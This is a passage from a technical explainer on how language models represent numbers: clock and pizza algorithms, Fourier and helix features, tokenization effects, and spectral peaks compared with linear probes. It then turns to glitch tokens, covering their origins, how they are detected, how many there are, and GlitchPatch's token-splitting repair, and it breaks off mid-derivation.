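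Networks that arrange numbers on circles in their embeddings can use different algorithms to add them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which weights its inputs the same way whatever they are and so can't be used to multiply them. Both kinds usually arranged the numbers on circles, but the network with constant attention used the circles differently.

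Zhong and colleagues call its method the pizza algorithm. It averages the two vectors, which gives a point inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)\right].$$

The direction of this point depends on the sum, so the network can work out the answer from the "slice" in which the point lies. The distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs, and this leaves a trace in the logits:

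$$z_c^{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad z_c^{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

On a twelve-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish such pairs with a single circle.

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Raw logits can contain a shift that softmax cancels, so comparing them is not ideal. But the network's accuracy, which such a shift cannot affect, also fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts. The accuracy of the ordinary-attention network did not depend on $a-b$.

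These can be counted as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) treats both as approximations of a single map from a torus (one circle for each input) to a circle for the sum. Their intermediate steps still differ, so predicting which input pairs the network will get wrong requires the more detailed description.

### Periodic features in pretrained models

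Ordinary addition has no wraparound, but pretrained language models also represent numbers periodically. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260. They chose that limit because GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for every number up to 520. The model got 99.74% of the test sums right.

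For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", they used $W_U$ to turn each layer's contribution into scores for the possible answers. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, the correct answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided, such as the MLP in layer 33, which raised even numbers. Across the test set, the strongest short periods in the scores were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The long-period components narrow the answer to roughly the right region of the number line, and the short-period components determine the exact number.

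To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered frequencies out of the attention and MLP outputs. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Removed | From both | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 5.94% | 99.12% | 35.89% |
| Short periods | 27.08% | 78.36% | 98.10% |

The errors also fit the explanation. When long-period components were removed from the MLPs, the model often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right final digit. When short-period components were removed from attention, it missed by less than 6. The experiment supports a split between coarse information in the MLPs and fine information in attention. It is weaker evidence for the role of the specific periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, because the short-period filter removed every component with a period of 10.4 or less, not only the peaks at those four.

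Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three pretrained models without fine-tuning: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top,$$

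with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. They took 100 as the longest period partly because people count in base 10.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests its helix description of numbers with activation patching. The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the hidden state above that number with the helix's approximation of the state for $a$, and measured how much the logit for $a+b$ rose. Copying the real hidden state raised it by 8.34 on average, compared with 7.21 for the helix, 6.13 for a PCA approximation with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial. The effect disappeared when the helix was fitted to numbers in a random order, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Erasing the helix directions hurt addition roughly as much as erasing the whole hidden state.

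Kantamneni and Tegmark call their score a logit difference, but it compares one token's logit in two runs, so a shift that is equal across all tokens would still affect the score. The erasure result doesn't depend on that choice of score.

The evidence does not fully support the claim that these models use the clock algorithm. Middle layers build a helix for $a+b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$, and later layers convert it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. They also used only numbers from 0 to 99, so that each input and answer was a single token. They note that Gemma 2, which tokenizes each digit separately, must need additional steps to combine digits into a number.

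### Training on addition with different tokens

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights. It reached only 94.44% accuracy, was often off by one, and showed no periodic peaks. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 53.95%, but with frozen pretrained number embeddings it reached 100% in all five runs. The researchers concluded that pretraining was crucial for this mechanism, but that conclusion depends on the fact that every number in their experiments was a single token.

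Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from random weights, only on addition. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has one token for every number from 0 to 999. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, so each took up to three tokens. In the other, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token. For each task, they tried two optimizers (procedures for updating the weights), Muon and AdamW, with two random seeds each.

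With either optimizer, the number embeddings for 9-digit addition had sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and linear probes could read off each number's remainder modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The model needed no pretraining on text, and it learned addition smoothly, without grokking.

On 3-digit addition, the representation varied with the optimizer and the seed. Training with Muon produced peaks, but not at these periods. With AdamW, the model generalised under one seed, after a sudden jump late in training, and never under the other. Probes for the remainders had near-chance accuracy. Fu and colleagues also tried to project the embeddings onto a circle with a separate place for each final digit. The projection classified 84% of held-out numbers correctly for a model trained on 9-digit sums, but only 11% for one trained on 3-digit sums, compared with 10% for guessing.

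Their explanation starts from what each output token requires. Take 123,999 + 456,002 = 580,001, which the tokenizer splits into 123 / 999, 456 / 002 and 580 / 001. For the last token, the model has to add 999 and 2, which makes 1,001, and keep only the last three digits. For the token before it, the model has to add 123, 456 and the carry. In general,

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

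where $i$ counts the groups from the right and the carry $\gamma_i$ is 0 or 1. Each output is thus a problem in modular addition, much like the one that Nanda and colleagues set their network. A number's remainder modulo 1000 also fixes its remainder modulo 2, 5 and 10, since all of these divide 1000. Fu and colleagues' models have tied embeddings, so the pressure to produce the right output acts directly on the table that they examined.

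In single-token addition, the sum never wraps around. For example, 123 + 456 is 579 whether the addition is modulo 1000, modulo 1111 or not modular at all, so the training data doesn't favour any particular period.

This equation holds only if the groups line up from the right, as they do here. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left produces this alignment for numbers of three, six or nine digits, but it splits 1,234,567 into 123 / 456 / 7. Unless the digits are padded or regrouped, many sums of numbers with one to nine digits will not fit the equation exactly.

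Fu and colleagues then changed the base in which they wrote the numbers, using 6-digit addition:

| Base | Remainders that probes could read | Factors with no common divisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | modulo 2, 5 and 10 | 2 × 5 |
| 15 | modulo 3, 5 and 15 | 3 × 5 |
| 16 | none above chance | none |

Under this kind of training, then, the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from the numeral system, not from anything special about those numbers. Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A remainder modulo 10 contains the same information as a pair of remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5, and the two can be added separately. For example, 7 becomes (1, 2) and 8 becomes (0, 3). Adding each part gives (1, 0), which corresponds to 5, the last digit of 15. A remainder modulo 16 can't be split this way, because 2 is the only prime factor of 16.

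The base-16 result counts against the simpler argument about divisors. If that argument were right, periods of 2, 4 and 8 should have appeared in base 16, since all three divide 16. They did not. The argument from independent factors fits the result better, but the evidence for it includes only one base without such factors. Bases 8 and 9 would test it further.

It would also be wrong to infer that a model has no periodic algorithm because these probes fail. Nanda and colleagues' network adds with frequencies such as 14/113, and 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors at all. A probe for the remainder modulo 10 is not designed to find a circle with some unrelated period. (The same dependence on the chosen labels reappears in the case of a model trained on Othello.)

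### Does the tokenizer explain the difference?

The 9-digit task has longer numbers and far more possible problems than the 3-digit task, as well as different tokens. Only about 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum of at most 999, so the 3-digit model was trained on each pair around a thousand times. The 9-digit model had so many possible sums that it would rarely be trained on the same long one twice. If a model can memorise its problems, a general method is less necessary, whatever its tokenizer.

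In an ablation in the appendix of *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues trained models on the same 6-digit addition task with two tokenizers. One split numbers into groups of three digits, and the other gave most numbers a single token. Only the model with the three-digit tokenizer developed peaks and readable remainders at 2, 5 and 10. The length of the numbers and the range of possible problems were the same for both, so neither can explain the difference between the models.

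But the ablation also changes how often each number token appears in training. A tokenizer with single tokens for six-digit numbers needs up to a million entries, compared with a thousand for groups of three. Each entry appears far less often in the same amount of text, so the model has much less opportunity to learn a good vector for it. If the single-token model never learned to add, its lack of periodic structure would also be weak evidence of how tokenization affects a model that can.

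The two comparisons are stronger together because they have different weaknesses. In 3-digit addition, each token appeared very often, but there were few distinct problems. In 6-digit addition with single tokens, there were plenty of problems, but each token appeared rarely. Periods 2, 5 and 10 did not appear in either case. Tokenization is the simplest common explanation, although each failure could have its own cause. A cleaner test would keep the 500,000 small sums and split their numbers into single digits. If the periods then appeared, the small number of problems could be ruled out as the cause of their absence.

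These results at least narrow Zhou and colleagues' conclusion about pretraining. Pretrained embeddings helped a great deal when each number was one token, but when numbers were split into several tokens, training on addition alone was enough to produce the periods.

### Encodings built by hand

Researchers can also design the vectors that represent numbers in a model. Kreitner and colleagues review two such encodings. The first, xVal, uses one learned vector for all numbers and multiplies it by the number's value. Normalisation interferes with the vector's length, so xVal has to fit all values into the range from −5 to 5, which limits its precision.

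The second, FoNE, encodes a number with sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. Each pair can be treated as a point on a circle, or a complex number of length 1. Addition then becomes simple multiplication,

$$e^{i w(x+y)} = e^{i w x}\, e^{i w y},$$

separately for each period and with no carrying. Nothing similar works for the product of $x$ and $y$. Kreitner and colleagues prove that, to get even one component of the product's encoding, a network has to combine many components of both inputs. Their alternative, BitTokens, uses the binary digits with which computers store decimal numbers, and small models trained with it learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) proposes another encoding that includes the number's value.

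These encodings change what an interpretability finding would mean. GPT-2 learned the periodic pattern in its number embeddings, whereas FoNE builds the same pattern into a model's input vectors.

### Spectral peaks and linear separability

Fu and colleagues' second result concerns the readout. To find periodic features, researchers usually compute a Fourier spectrum of the number embeddings. Let $x_n$ be the embedding of the number $n$, for $n$ from 0 to $N-1$. Llama 3's tokenizer gives $N = 1000$. For each frequency $\nu = k/N$, with $k$ from 0 to $N-1$, one computes

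$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}$$

and plots the power $\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2$. A peak at $\nu = 1/10$ means that something in the embeddings repeats every ten numbers. The total power for a period $T$ also includes the shorter waves that fit into it:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2.$$

It is tempting to conclude from a large $\Phi_{10}$ that the model has sorted numbers by their last digit. Fu and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows why this doesn't follow. For a period $T$ that divides $N$:

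- If $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can classify $n \bmod T$ above chance.
- For any $T \ge 2$, $C > 0$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, there are embeddings with $\Phi_T > C$ for which no linear classifier has accuracy above $1/T + \varepsilon$.

In words, some power at the period is necessary for a linear probe to work, but no amount of power is sufficient.

This is because $\Phi_T$ depends only on the average of each group of numbers with the same remainder, not on the spread within each group, $S_W$. If $S_B$ is the covariance matrix of these averages, which describes how far apart they are, then $\Phi_T = N\,\mathrm{tr}(S_B)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the variances.

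The proof uses one-dimensional embeddings of the form

$$x_n = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor.$$

With $T = 2$, $A = 1$ and the numbers 0 to 5, two values of $B$ are enough to show the problem:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| $B = 10$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In the first row, a cut at 0.5 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best single cut gets four out of six right. With a thousand numbers, the best cut would get 50.1% right. Yet $\Phi_2$ is 1.5 in both rows, because the average odd number is 1 above the average even number in both.

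The first half of the theorem is slightly too strong as worded. If the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the even and odd groups both average 0, so $\Phi_2 = 0$, but a cut at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. The statement holds for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, because when all the group averages coincide, the best fit gives every input zero weight. The theorem's second half, which matters more for the criticism of spectra, is unaffected.

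### The same peaks in four places

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained a transformer, Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) and an LSTM (a much older recurrent design) on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They also used a very simple "embedding" that represents each number by how often it occurs in the text.

They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

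$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

A kappa of 0% means chance-level accuracy, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For the last digit, a kappa of 85% corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

| | Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 | Kappa, modulo 2 | Kappa, modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance |
| Frequency of each number | yes | chance | chance |

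The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but in some directions the spread within its groups outweighed the differences between groups. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, the LSTM's kappa rose to 85% modulo 2 and 39% modulo 10.

The last row of the table suggests that the peaks come from how often people write each number. People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than their neighbours, so the frequencies follow a periodic pattern. A model can learn that pattern without learning anything else about last digits.

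Changes to the transformer's training data support this. In all of the following conditions the peaks stayed much the same, while the probe's score for the last digit fell:

| Training data | Kappa, modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6% |
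| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | chance |

Readable remainders therefore depend on several sources of information, including the words around a number and other nearby numbers. The optimizer also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Muon did better than AdamW for the transformer (85.4% to 72.1%) and for Gated DeltaNet, but slightly worse for Mamba-2, another recurrent model. Word2vec and PPMI, two older methods that learn word vectors from word co-occurrence, had clear peaks but kappas of only 29.3% and 27.1%.

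Existing pretrained models did far better. In eight of them, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. Probes for remainders modulo 7 performed at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where kappa was 84.4%. For numbers up to 999,999, which take several tokens, Fu and colleagues probed the middle-layer hidden state at the last token and could usually read the last three digits. These models had therefore combined information from more than one token.

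### Spectra and causal tests

Fu and colleagues write that earlier studies, including those of Nanda and Zhou, inferred from Fourier spectra that models had learned modular structure. They are right that this inference is unreliable, but their description is not entirely fair to either study.

Nanda and colleagues presented the spectrum only as suggestive evidence. Their main claim rests on the ablations, in which removing particular frequencies damaged the network and removing the rest improved it. If an LSTM had peaks it didn't use, removing them would not damage it. So Theorem 1 gives no reason to doubt their account of the modulo-113 network.

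The criticism applies more to Zhou and colleagues, though only to part of their work. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, their filtering experiments changed both the accuracy and the kind of error as they expected. They had no such interventions for other pretrained models. For GPT-J and Phi-2, they relied on spectra and on the fact that most errors were multiples of 10. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, whose internals they could not examine, they had only the errors. They also took peaks in the token embeddings of several models as a sign that Fourier features were common, but Fu and colleagues found such peaks even in raw word counts. GPT-2-XL's embeddings do pass the stricter test, with a kappa of 99.4% modulo 10, so the conclusion was right for that model, although a spectrum alone could not justify it.

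Linear separability is limited evidence because a probe shows only that a remainder can be decoded. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on 6-digit and 9-digit addition. The model trained on the original text, whose remainders were readable, learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But random replacement also destroys everything else the text could have taught the model about numbers, so the faster learning may not come from the readable remainders.

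Stretching one axis of the embeddings changes the power at each frequency, so a peak can grow or shrink without any change in what a linear probe could decode. Separability avoids this problem because its usual measure, the largest eigenvalue of $S_W^{-1}S_B$, stays the same under any invertible linear map. This eigenvalue compares the spread between groups with the spread within them along the best direction.

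A Fourier spectrum may seem to lack structure only because the numbers are in the wrong order. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime have dense-looking spectra, with power at nearly every frequency, and researchers took this as a sign that multiplication needed a less interpretable algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the density came from the readout. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. When the numbers are listed in that order, multiplying two of them means adding their positions in the list. A Fourier transform along this order gives a sparse spectrum, and the network turns out to multiply by adding on a clock.

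## Glitch tokens

When Fu and colleagues gave each six-digit number its own token, each token appeared only rarely in training. Ordinary vocabularies also contain tokens that are rare or absent in the training text. Some of these, called glitch tokens, make a model behave very strangely.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding such tokens by accident. They were clustering the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. Most clusters made sense, so they looked up the token nearest to each cluster's average, expecting a typical member. They kept getting the same odd strings, such as ␣SolidGoldMagikarp, ␣TheNitromeFan and cloneembedreportprint, which rarely belonged to the cluster.

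Many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average embedding of the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins report in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) that ␣SolidGoldMagikarp was 0.063 from this average in GPT-J, compared with a mean distance of 1.003 for all tokens.

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat ␣SolidGoldMagikarp, it answered "distribute", and it repeated ␣TheNitromeFan as "182". An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 was more erratic and responded to some tokens with evasions ("I can't hear you") or insults. For ␣guiActiveUn, it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even though the temperature was set to 0, which should produce the same answer every time. They guessed that several continuations were almost tied, so tiny rounding errors could decide between them.

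They then tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that the models had trouble repeating. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were often word fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

*SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces many glitch tokens to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are users of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one post at a time. Another user, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Other tokens came from the code of online shops, Minecraft logs and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three contain all or part of the Japanese for "thirty-one", apparently because the game once ran a promotion with the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

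### Why some token vectors stay untrained

Developers may build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, more carefully filtered one. A username that is common in the first collection can get its own token but hardly appear in the second. The *Glitch Token Catalog* searched for GPT-2's tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of the model's training data, and found EStreamFrame in none of the 20,610 files. Many of the documented glitch tokens were similarly rare in OpenWebText, although it is not the original data.

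Byte-pair encoding can also leave behind fragments that were needed only to build longer tokens. To create ␣TheNitromeFan, it first had to create ␣TheNitrome. Once both exist, the tokenizer encodes the full username as the longer token, so the model receives ␣TheNitrome only when "Fan" does not follow. The two tokens have neighbouring vocabulary numbers, 42089 and 42090, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* found neither in OpenWebText. The paper suggests using such neighbouring numbers as a warning sign, since they can be checked without access to the model or its training data.

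Training affects an unused token's vectors differently depending on which table they are in. The loss at each position is $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that comes next. An input vector can affect this loss only if its token is in the text, so if the token never appears, the gradient for its input vector is zero and training on the text does not change the vector.

Output vectors receive a gradient at every position, because softmax compares all the vocabulary entries each time. If $h$ is the final hidden state after normalisation, the gradient for entry $i$ is

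$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y])\,h,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 if $i$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For an unused token it is always 0. With learning rate $\eta$, a step of ordinary gradient descent is therefore

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i - \eta\, p_i\, h.$$

Each step moves an unused token's output vector away from the current hidden state, which lowers the token's logit. Over many positions, the output vectors of unused tokens all move in roughly the same direction, away from the typical hidden state. The push weakens as $p_i$ approaches zero. These updates train the model not to predict the token, but they carry no information about what the token means.

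Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. For an unused input vector $e_i$, this is the only change:

$$e_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,e_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the vector keeps only about 5% of its length after 100,000 steps.

| Model | Input vector of an unused token | Output vector of an unused token |
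|---|---|---|
| Separate tables, no weight decay | stays at its random starting value | moves away from typical hidden states |
| Separate tables, weight decay | shrinks towards zero | moves away from typical hidden states, while decay shrinks it |
| Tied tables | same as the output vector | moves away from typical hidden states, while any decay shrinks it |

When someone types a glitch token, the model receives an input vector that its layers never learned to process. To repeat the token, the model would also have to raise a logit that training consistently pushed down.

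One comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* attributed the clustering of glitch tokens near the average embedding to GPT-2's tied input and output embeddings, and predicted that it would not generalise to GPT-3. This can't be checked directly because OpenAI never released GPT-3's vectors, but GPT-J is evidence against tying being necessary. According to another comment, GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, yet its glitch tokens are even closer to the average than those of the smallest GPT-2. Weight decay is a better explanation for GPT-J. Its 28 nearest tokens were all between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from the average, as one would expect if weight decay had shrunk their vectors to almost the same point.

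However, closeness to the average is not a reliable sign of a glitch token. In GPT-2-XL, which also has tied embeddings, Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens among those farthest from the average. After three examples of the repetition task, GPT-2-XL repeated 43 of 85 glitch tokens, compared with 18 for the smallest GPT-2 and 17 for GPT-J.

### Land and Bartolo's detector

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, avoid assuming that untrained vectors lie in the same place in every model. Their method has four steps:

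1. Set aside special tokens, tokens that do not decode to valid text, and entries that the tokenizer can never produce from their own text.
2. Give every remaining token a score. A low score means that the token is probably under-trained.
3. Take the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores as candidates.
4. Prompt the model to repeat each candidate. Confirm the candidate as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

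For a model with separate input and output embedding tables, the score is the length of the token's input vector, $\lVert e_i\rVert$. This works because weight decay shrinks the vectors of unused tokens toward zero, while training keeps the others longer. Without weight decay, a short vector would be much weaker evidence that a token was unused.

For a model with tied tables, Land and Bartolo compare each vector with those of entries that they already know to be unused. Developers often add such entries to round up the size of the vocabulary. GPT-J, for instance, has 143 dummy tokens that bring its total to 50,400. Let $R$ be a set of unused entries, and let $c$ be a unit vector along the first principal component of the table, which serves as an estimate of what all the rows have in common. The score is a cosine distance, computed after removing that component:

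$$u_i' = u_i - \langle u_i, c\rangle\, c, \qquad \bar u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r', \qquad d_i = 1 - \cos(u_i', \bar u).$$

Vector lengths and cosines depend on the coordinates, so it is safest to calculate them from the original trained weights, without folding or centring.

Land and Bartolo checked the method on an OLMo model by running the repetition test on the whole vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed. The shortlist of 993 candidates contained 175 of these failures, so testing only the shortlist would have found 92% of them with 2% of the tests. About 18% of the shortlisted tokens failed, compared with 0.4% of the whole vocabulary. In most of the models they examined, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained by this standard.

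### Other detectors and other counts

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews several other ways to choose candidates. GlitchHunter builds a graph of neighbouring token vectors and looks for clusters, since glitch tokens often lie close together. It would work less well on a glitch token whose vector was still at its own random starting point. GlitchProber trains a classifier on hidden states and attention patterns, so it first needs a sample of known glitch tokens.

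Wu and colleagues' own method looks at the model's predictions. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and measure the entropy of its next prediction:

$$H(t) = -\sum_v P(v \mid t)\log P(v \mid t).$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and high when it spreads the probability over many. From a starting token, GlitchMiner uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest entropy. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it tested were glitch tokens, 10.5% more than with earlier methods. Wu and colleagues counted a token as a glitch token only if it failed three differently worded repetition tests.

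High entropy in a model's predictions is a useful clue to glitch tokens, but a search for it could miss tokens that the model gets confidently wrong. For example, ChatGPT reliably repeated ␣SolidGoldMagikarp as "distribute". A method based on vectors could still find such a token.

The number of glitch tokens depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced a broader test called GlitchQuiz. It asks a model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and a token that fails any of the three is a glitch token. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied it in *GlitchPatch* to every vocabulary entry of ten models, including these:

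| Model | Vocabulary | Glitch tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.9% |

These shares are far higher than the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo typically found, but the two studies used different tests, so the gap doesn't show that vocabularies have become much worse. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens in Tang and colleagues' count failed only the character-counting task, and a model can have a well-trained vector for a word and still miscount its letters. The repetition tests differ too. Land and Bartolo require the model to give some probability to the exact token, whereas GlitchQuiz accepts any output that spells the right text. A model that repeats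 a string in several pieces would therefore pass GlitchQuiz's repetition test but could fail Land and Bartolo's.

The two Llama models share a vocabulary, but the larger one fails on 28% fewer tokens. Whether a token is a glitch token therefore depends partly on the model, not just on the tokenizer. Rarity does not fully explain glitch tokens either. The token ".[" is on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of weird tokens, but the *Glitch Token Catalog* found it in all but six of the 20,610 OpenWebText files.

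Newer models still have tokens that would count under a narrow definition. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, points to the token ␣Nameeee, which the models treated as an emoji or a mathematical expression. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, recovered a well-known Chinese glitch token from the output table of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B without running the model. Tang and colleagues also cite online reports of problems in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. These reports are weaker evidence because outsiders cannot inspect those models' vectors. The GPT-6 report describes an endless loop of repeated tokens, which could have another cause.

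### Repair by splitting the string

If the problem lies in one token's vectors, spelling the same string with other tokens might fix it. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke so many normal tokens that the total number of failures rose. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails on a word it used to handle correctly.

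After the tokenizer has split a text, GlitchPatch replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same string. It doesn't change the tokenizer, the model's weights or the text. To choose the sequence, it lists the possible splits, ranks them with a quick estimate, and tests up to eight of them on repetition, spelling and counting. It accepts the best one only if the model also passes a separate set of prompts.

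Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best competing method, which adds trained parameters to the model, fixed 70.7%. GlitchPatch doesn't replace normal tokens, so none of them got worse in its vocabulary tests.

The particular split matters a great deal:

| Replacement for the glitch token | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
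|---|---|---|---|
| The two pieces from which the tokenizer built it | 38% | 42% | 44% |
| Single characters or bytes, any length | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| The split that GlitchPatch chose | 85% | 88% | 89% |

In Qwen3.8-27B, the fix rate also rose with the number of available splits, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three splits to 98.7% for tokens with more than fifty. Part of this rise may be because more splits give more chances to pass the tests. About 5% of the glitch tokens were single bytes or other short units with no alternative split, so GlitchPatch could not repair them.

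### The entry or the knowledge

Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name behind an icon library. Given the name as one word, the model described a game about building forts, but given "fort awesome", it described the icon library. GlitchPatch produced the right answer for the one-word spelling too. The model's weights already contained the information, but the model did not retrieve it from the single token.

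The 85% fix rate is not by itself evidence that models have learned what the strings mean. A model can repeat a string it has never seen, and GPT-J repeated all 100 nonsense strings in Rumbelow and Watkins's comparison. Splitting a string into smaller pieces can also make spelling and counting easier, whatever the model has learned about the word. Questions about what a string refers to are a better test. Tang and colleagues asked five models such questions about 2,000 glitch tokens per model, and GlitchPatch raised accuracy from 43.7% to 69.3%. Its splits were not chosen for this task, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that the models had often learned what the strings refer to.

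For those strings, the vocabulary entry is the main cause of failure. The cause of the remaining failures is harder to determine, because the model might have learned nothing about the string, or GlitchPatch might not have found a split that retrieves what the model learned.

This affects what a probe can establish. Suppose a researcher gave a model the single token for "fortawesome" and found no trace of software in its hidden states. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model knows nothing about the library, since another split of the same string could give a different result. (How well models handle unusual splits of ordinary words is a separate matter.)

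### Untrained tokens in word lists

Rumbelow and Watkins originally used nearest-token lists to interpret their clusters, but the lists were misleading. When they later listed the nearest neighbours of individual tokens, the same anomalous tokens appeared for almost any token they chose.

A little geometry explains why. Suppose that ordinary tokens all lie at a distance $r$ from the average of the vocabulary, and let $\theta$ be the angle between two of them as seen from that average. The distance between the two is

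$$d = r\sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}.$$

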